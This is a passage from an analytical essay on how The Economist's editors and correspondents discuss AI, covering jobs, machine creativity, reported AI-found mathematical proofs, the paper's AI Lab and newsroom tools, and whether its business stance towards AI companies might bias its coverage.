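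Even so, he expects people to stay in charge. He praised as "a great paper" *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to change to use it, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising it. Cukier compared AI to power tools, for which people set the limits and handle the unusual cases. He said that "really idiotic companies" let the machine run amok. Hassabis rejected the "normal technology" label the following month. There is also a tension within Cukier's own view, because a supervisor who can't follow a machine's reasoning will struggle to spot a plausible mistake before it does harm, even if they can test its results and restrict its powers.

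Cukier said that nobody really knows how AI will affect employment, but "I don't think we're going to be out of work", though almost all jobs would change. He asked listeners to imagine that the price of a cancer test fell from $1,500 to a penny. Many people who do such tests might lose their jobs, but a toilet could then run one at every flush, doctors would catch cancers much earlier and health workers might earn their money in other ways. The example shows why it is a mistake to change one thing and hold everything else fixed, but it doesn't show that there will be as many new jobs as old ones. Seedcamp, an investment firm that interviewed him some years earlier, summarised part of that conversation as being about how to respond to "the job displacement that AI will bring about". He may have become more relaxed since, although the wording is the firm's. So far the evidence on total employment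 supports him, but the evidence on young people in exposed jobs is less favourable to his view.

He has since raised a different worry about work, that skill in using AI will become a new source of inequality. He predicted that AI would double the output or quality of many people's work, while a few would improve tenfold, according to *Harnessing AI without losing the human touch*, the private bank Weatherbys' account of a London dinner that seems to date from 2026.

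Cukier wants companies to be cautious with data, and he cited Edmund Burke, the 18th-century conservative thinker, in favour of careful reform. But with language models he said "go for it". He thinks a company with five good ideas, five middling ones and five laughable ones should try all 15, even the ones that cost too much. A much-discussed study had found that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, and he was impressed that 5% worked. He expects the best ideas to come from individuals improvising at home in the evening to meet a deadline, though he didn't mention that they may paste confidential documents into a chatbot. The interview's title, *Go All In on AI*, is a fair description of his view of experiments with language models.

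He also said that people under 30, and especially under 25, were "very anti AI". He compared them to the anti-smoking campaigners of the 1990s and 2000s, some of whom just didn't want to enrich tobacco companies. He had only anecdotes to support this. At the London dinner he added that students had booed Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for mentioning AI at a graduation ceremony, and joked that they had graduated only by getting ChatGPT to write their essays. If there is any truth in the joke, many young people use AI despite disliking it, so "rejected", the word he used in December, is too strong.

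### Can machines only imitate?

In 2023 Chace pointed out that machines could write music in the style of Bach that moved listeners more than the original. Cukier replied, on Chace's account, that machines can only imitate existing creators and can't invent a new type of art. He argued similarly at the dinner that AI gives "the median answer", whereas invention relies on the new. If ChatGPT had existed before Copernicus, it would have put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motion, because all its training texts did.

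The evidence in *Framers* already made the claim about imitation doubtful. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so it had nobody to imitate. Language models do begin by imitating, because they are first trained to predict text. But companies then train them on problems with checkable answers and reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer, even when that answer is very unusual.

A proof from 2026 refutes the claim in its general form. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Claude had no earlier proof to copy, but humans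 still did some of the framing. Bernhard Riemann had posed the question, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he is quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cukier could reasonably say that this repeats the halicin story with a much stronger machine.

A result from the previous month is more awkward for him. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Computer scientists had built many other results on this assumption, and the median answer in the literature would have been that no subexponential algorithm existed. Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof and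 that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

This comes close to passing Cukier's Copernicus test. But computer scientists had already stated the hypothesis precisely, and a computer could check the refutation, whereas Copernicus had to decide for himself what to question. His system also didn't at first predict the planets' positions much better than the old one, so astronomers couldn't quickly tell that he was right. The 3-SAT result shows that a machine can overturn a belief found throughout its training texts. Neither result shows a machine coming up with a question that nobody had thought of, or replacing the basic concepts of a whole field, which is what *Framers* means by inventing a frame.

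These results are even less useful for judging whether AI can create new art forms. An art form succeeds only if other artists and audiences take it up, which may take decades, whereas a computer can check a proof in hours or days. That would make it hard to train a machine to create art forms the way companies train models to do mathematics.

The proofs don't help settle whether AI is conscious, since a system might find one without experiencing anything. At the dinner Cukier called AI both superintelligent and "stunted", and said it was all *logos* and no *mythos*. Success in mathematics, the purest *logos*, fits that description well. But he hasn't said clearly what a machine would have to do to show it had *mythos*, so it is hard to see what evidence could change his mind.

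## What do the technology editors and correspondents say about AI, and how does their newsroom use it?

### How the coverage changed

Calum Chace argued with Cukier about AGI on the London Futurists podcast. In *Kenn Cukier* (2023), his article about the episode, he wrote that The Economist "used to delight in sneering about AI hype" in the first few years after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. By 2023 he found it hard to think of any media outlet that understood or explained AI better, and he gave Cukier some of the credit. He still complained that the paper didn't look more than about five years ahead, so it avoided discussing what AGI would mean, or an economy in which machines do nearly all paid work.

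Cukier replied that newspapers have not generally tried to look that far ahead. He accepted that informed speculation could help readers decide what to study or which career to enter. But his defence depends heavily on his estimate that AGI was fifty years away. If it is ten years away, a five-year horizon covers much of what leads up to it.

He described the paper's scepticism as a virtue. In the interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he said The Economist had "always" told readers to be wary of boosters, and did so almost by reflex. As an example of how scepticism should work, he cited the Great Barrington Declaration, in which scientists proposed in 2020 to shield vulnerable people from covid-19 and let everyone else live normally. Many journalists dismissed the idea at once, he said, whereas The Economist's science team spent three pages on it and concluded that it wouldn't work. People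 involved in the declaration thanked him for taking it seriously. By that standard, it would have been wrong for the paper to sneer at AI, even when the hype deserved it.

Two articles from around 2015 suggest that Chace's history is a bit too simple. One was subtitled "Artificial intelligence scares people—excessively so", which a blogger quoted with approval in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015). But in *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*, The Economist wrote that dismissing fears about AI as science fiction "seems like self-deception" when famous scientists and technologists voice them, and that the question was "how to worry wisely".

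Both articles were about fear of AI, whereas Chace and Cukier mostly talked about hype. A newspaper can be sceptical of hype and still take warnings seriously, or it can dismiss both. The distinction matters more now that the same chief executives make the sales pitches and issue the warnings. By 2026 The Economist was taking the warnings seriously. In *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an unsigned article from that year, it wrote that AI "has not yet caused a calamity, but it might", and that the latest models were extraordinarily good hackers. The models of 2015 could not do this, so the paper may have changed its tone because the technology changed, not because its earlier view was wrong.

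### Tom Standage's special report of 2016

Standage, now the deputy editor, wrote a special report on AI for the issue of 25 June 2016. It compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and took its theme from the "machinery question", which the economist David Ricardo raised in 1821 when he asked whether workers were right to think that machines often harmed their interests.

The report was fairly optimistic about jobs because most of them consist of several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the product gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, so employers need more people for the tasks the machine can't do. The report's examples came from the economist James Bessen and were summarised by the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2016). In 19th-century America, machines let a weaver make 50 times as much coarse cloth in an hour. Cloth became cheaper, demand grew and the number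 of weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900.

This argument depends on a large increase in sales. If each yard of cloth takes one-fiftieth of the labour, mills must sell 50 times as much to keep the same number of weavers, and 200 times as much to employ four times as many. (This assumes that weavers' hours stayed the same and that the whole improvement came in those years.) America's population grew about sixfold over the period, and people who owned very few clothes wanted more of them. It is less clear that demand for tax returns would grow 50-fold.

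Bessen's other example was the cash machine. America had about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet the number of bank tellers had risen from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and tellers spent more time on sales and customer service. This is good evidence that a machine can take over a job's best-known task without destroying the job. But American employment grew by about 40% over those 30 years, while the number of tellers grew by only 10%, so tellers became a smaller part of the workforce.

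Bessen also found that between 1982 and 2012 employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, such as graphic design. Within an industry, those jobs displaced the ones that used computers less. He concluded that automation helps workers who can learn the new tools, which leaves open what happens to workers who can't. Cukier later expressed a similar worry about unequal skill in using AI.

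The Economist expected the change to cause some hardship. According to passages Wladawsky-Berger quotes from the issue, wages in the 19th century took decades to fully reflect industrialisation, and governments took a century to respond with new education and welfare systems. The paper expected AI to spread faster than industrialisation did. It wanted more on-the-job training, and benefits and pensions that stay with workers when they change employers.

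The weak employment figures for young people in jobs exposed to AI could be the start of such a transition, but they could also be an early sign that AI is unlike earlier machines. The 2016 argument includes no deadline for the new jobs to appear, so a few bad years for graduates can't refute it.

The issue gave existential risk much less weight. The leader that accompanied the report, *March of the machines* (2016), mentioned that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk wondered whether AI could get out of control and bring about "a sci-fi conflict between people and machines". In Wladawsky-Berger's summary, many experts dismissed such concerns and thought the real threat was economic. History is a decent guide to how labour markets absorb machines, but a comparison with the Industrial Revolution was never likely to help with existential risk, because steam engines couldn't deceive their operators.

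### Standage, Hern and Jha in 2025 and 2026

Nine years later, Standage was still reasoning from earlier technologies. AI was one of the themes in his signed letter of 10 November 2025, *Tom Standage's ten trends to watch in 2026*. Standage (2025) wrote that huge spending on AI infrastructure might be hiding weakness in the American economy, and asked whether the bubble would burst. He cited railways, electricity and the internet as evidence that a crash "would not mean that the technology does not have real value", though it could do wide economic damage. He did not say when a crash might come. He did predict that concern about jobs, particularly graduates' jobs, would deepen, which could happen even if AI destroyed no jobs.

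His letter for 2027 came out on 17 November 2026. According to Fayn's *The Economist'e göre 2027'ye damga vuracak 10 gelişme* (2026), a Turkish summary, the themes to watch include public reactions against AI and the future of AI investment, so he evidently thought the previous year's question about a bubble was still open. *Diese 10 Trends werden unsere Welt im Jahr 2027 kennzeichnen* (2026), a German version, quotes his foreword as saying that modern life sometimes feels like a science-fiction story with only the aliens missing, and that AI sometimes takes on a life of its own.

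In 2016 the paper used "sci-fi" to describe a remote fear, and ten years later Standage used the genre to describe the news. The foreword is too playful to support much more interpretation, especially in translation. "A life of its own" could refer to AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, or just to a technology that has spread faster than anyone planned.

Alex Hern discussed the more alarming possibilities in a September 2026 podcast about pausing AI development. The Economist listed human extinction among the topics, along with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The published notes include the question Hern was answering but not his answer. They show that Chace's complaint about the paper looking only a short way ahead is out of date, at least on this subject.

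The previous day's article had a more informative headline, *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*, which places the difficulty in politics. How hard it is to agree depends on what the rivals want. If each would stop once it was sure the others had stopped too, inspectors who could check the largest data centres would solve much of the problem. But if one of them would rather carry on alone while the others stopped, an agreement also needs penalties that outweigh the value of the lead. In Davos, Amodei treated Google DeepMind as the easier case and China as the harder one.

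Hern also appeared with Alok Jha in an episode of Babbage in early 2026 about "world models". A world model learns to predict what will happen next in a scene from how it looks now and what somebody does in it, whereas a language model learns to predict text. A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of picking up a glass and choose one that doesn't break it. The episode also covered Google's Project Genie, which uses a world model to generate scenes that a user can move around in.

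The notes to the episode, which appear with those to The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton*, call language models' incomplete understanding of physical reality an "undeniable blind spot" and ask whether world models could fix it. The notes are unsigned, so "undeniable" may not be Hern's or Jha's word. It is also a little strong, because language models can answer many questions about how objects behave. It is harder to establish whether their mistakes come from learning mainly from text or would disappear with more training. The three outside guests were Yann LeCun of AMI Labs, Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind and Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway, a video-generation company. All three organisations are developing world models, so the guests had reason to think that language models lack something important.

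Jha has given airtime to nearly the opposite view. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work on neural networks, told him that such networks can think, reason and understand the world, and could eventually do so better than human brains. The episode's full title, *AI is more human than you think*, sums up Hinton's position. Jha's choice of guests suggests that he considers the question unsettled, or at least wants listeners to hear both sides, but it doesn't show which side he finds more convincing.

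### AI in the newsroom

In December 2017, five years before ChatGPT, The Economist trained a program on articles from its science and technology section, then printed an article it generated, unedited. The program had picked up the house style and favourite topics, but its sentences, such as "A single organ is a large amount of energy", meant nothing. The paper's writers had "a few years left, at least", according to the subtitle. The human correspondent was relieved to have a job to come back to after Christmas.

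That was a joke, but also a decent forecast. The article also cited a survey in which AI researchers expected computers to write school essays by the mid-2020s, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022.

The Economist now has an AI Lab, which Ludwig Siegele discussed in 2025 as senior editor for AI initiatives. According to the summary of his interview in Newsroom Robots' *Inside The Economist’s AI Playbook*, the lab works like a startup inside the company, free to test bold ideas and move quickly. It is meant to prepare, years ahead, for a future in which machines may do much of the work of producing journalism, while protecting The Economist's identity. Luke Bradley-Jones, the company's president, described a more commercial aim at a London conference in September 2025. According to a blogger's live notes, *The Economist in the age of AI* (2025), the lab is trying to keep The Economist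 among the few apps people still have on their phones in a future where AI agents do most things for them.

Siegele's team has experimented with dubbing TikTok videos into other languages and with a bot that deals with the Supreme Court. For work inside the newsroom, he singled out translation, research and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user gives it. He also said getting colleagues to adopt tools was harder than building them. The summary has no figures for how many journalists use these tools.

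Cukier explained the thinking behind some of the other tools to Info-Tech Research Group. When generative AI arrived, many of his colleagues had ideas for producing more material. Then they realised that every other media company was planning the same thing, and that readers value The Economist partly because it gives them less to read. So the paper used AI to write short summaries of its articles. Human editors check these summaries, but they did not check at least one of the paper's podcast transcripts. There was a risk that subscribers would read the summaries and skip the articles, but the paper decided to try the summaries and find out.

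The staff also have a chatbot called Ask Ann, named after a colleague who answers journalists' questions about everything from housing allowances to how to avoid being kidnapped on an assignment. Cukier called the bot a lifesaver for Ann, and staff can still ask her if it doesn't help. This works well when the bot gives no answer or an obviously useless one, but a journalist who gets a plausible wrong answer may not realise there is any reason to ask her. Such an error matters much more when the question is about kidnapping than when it is about a housing allowance.

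The paper dropped one experiment, audio translations of its short news briefs. Readers liked them, but Cukier said they weren't quite good enough to justify the effort. This is compatible with Siegele's enthusiasm for translation, because a reporter who wants the gist of a foreign document can put up with awkward sentences that fall short of what subscribers expect from The Economist's audio.

Cukier and Siegele seem to expect different amounts of change. Cukier said none of the current projects would reshape the business, and quoted an editor who blurted out in a meeting that most of them wouldn't work but the paper would be ready when something did. Siegele suggested the next phase might require rethinking the journalist's role. But they may only have been talking about different periods, since Cukier was describing today's tools and Siegele's lab is supposed to look years ahead.

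### Does competition with AI companies affect the coverage?

The Economist has refused to license its articles to AI companies, although The Guardian, The Washington Post, News Corp and many other publishers have made deals with OpenAI. *Why The Economist isn’t doing AI deals but has launched on Substack* (Tobitt, 2025) reports Bradley-Jones's explanation. He sees products like ChatGPT as publishing platforms, and asked why anyone would license much content "to a competitor platform", particularly one that doesn't intend to send readers on to the publisher. He didn't rule out The Economist appearing on such platforms one day. He wasn't planning to sue, partly because the company is relatively small. It was using Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure firm, to block the scrapers that AI companies use to copy web pages automatically.

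The Economist does work with Google, which put The World Ahead, Standage's annual, into NotebookLM so that readers could ask questions about it. NotebookLM runs on Google's Gemini models, although Bradley-Jones suggested, according to the blogger's notes, that it isn't really a language model in the usual sense. The better distinction is that a featured notebook carries The Economist's name and draws on material the paper chose to supply, whereas a general chatbot can answer the same question without mentioning the paper.

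These arrangements could bias the coverage. A publisher that regards OpenAI as a competitor might be keen to report its failures, and one that works with Google might go easier on Google. The business strategy could create a subtler bias. Bradley-Jones wants to sell a "human crafted" product that will be hard for AI to replicate, so the company has an interest in believing that it will stay hard. On the other hand, a paper that takes no licensing money from AI companies doesn't risk losing such income by annoying them.

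The articles aren't consistently hostile. Between them, the two Mythos articles defended Amodei's warnings and called for more regulation. A vindictive competitor would be unlikely to choose the headline *America should not imprison frontier AI*, though the article's subtitle also called for better regulation. Cukier encourages companies to experiment with language models. The lab is preparing for much of journalism to be automated, which suggests that not everyone at the company believes its marketing.

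A handful of articles can't settle the matter, because anyone can pick examples that suit their case. Publishers signed their deals at different times, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could rate the tone of each paper's articles about OpenAI before and after it signed, then compare the change with that over the same months at papers that never signed, including The Economist. If coverage became friendlier only at the papers that signed, money would be a plausible reason. Even then, publishers that were already growing more positive about AI might have been more likely to sign.

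If there is a bias, it is most likely to appear in stories about copyright, scraping and search, which affect the company's own revenue. Bradley-Jones said that Google had never been a big part of the paper's traffic, so it has less to lose than many publishers. Even so, the company publishing unsigned articles on those subjects has a financial interest in them. The Economist's commercial interest in whether AI might escape human control is much less direct, and it is hard to say which answer would sell more subscriptions.
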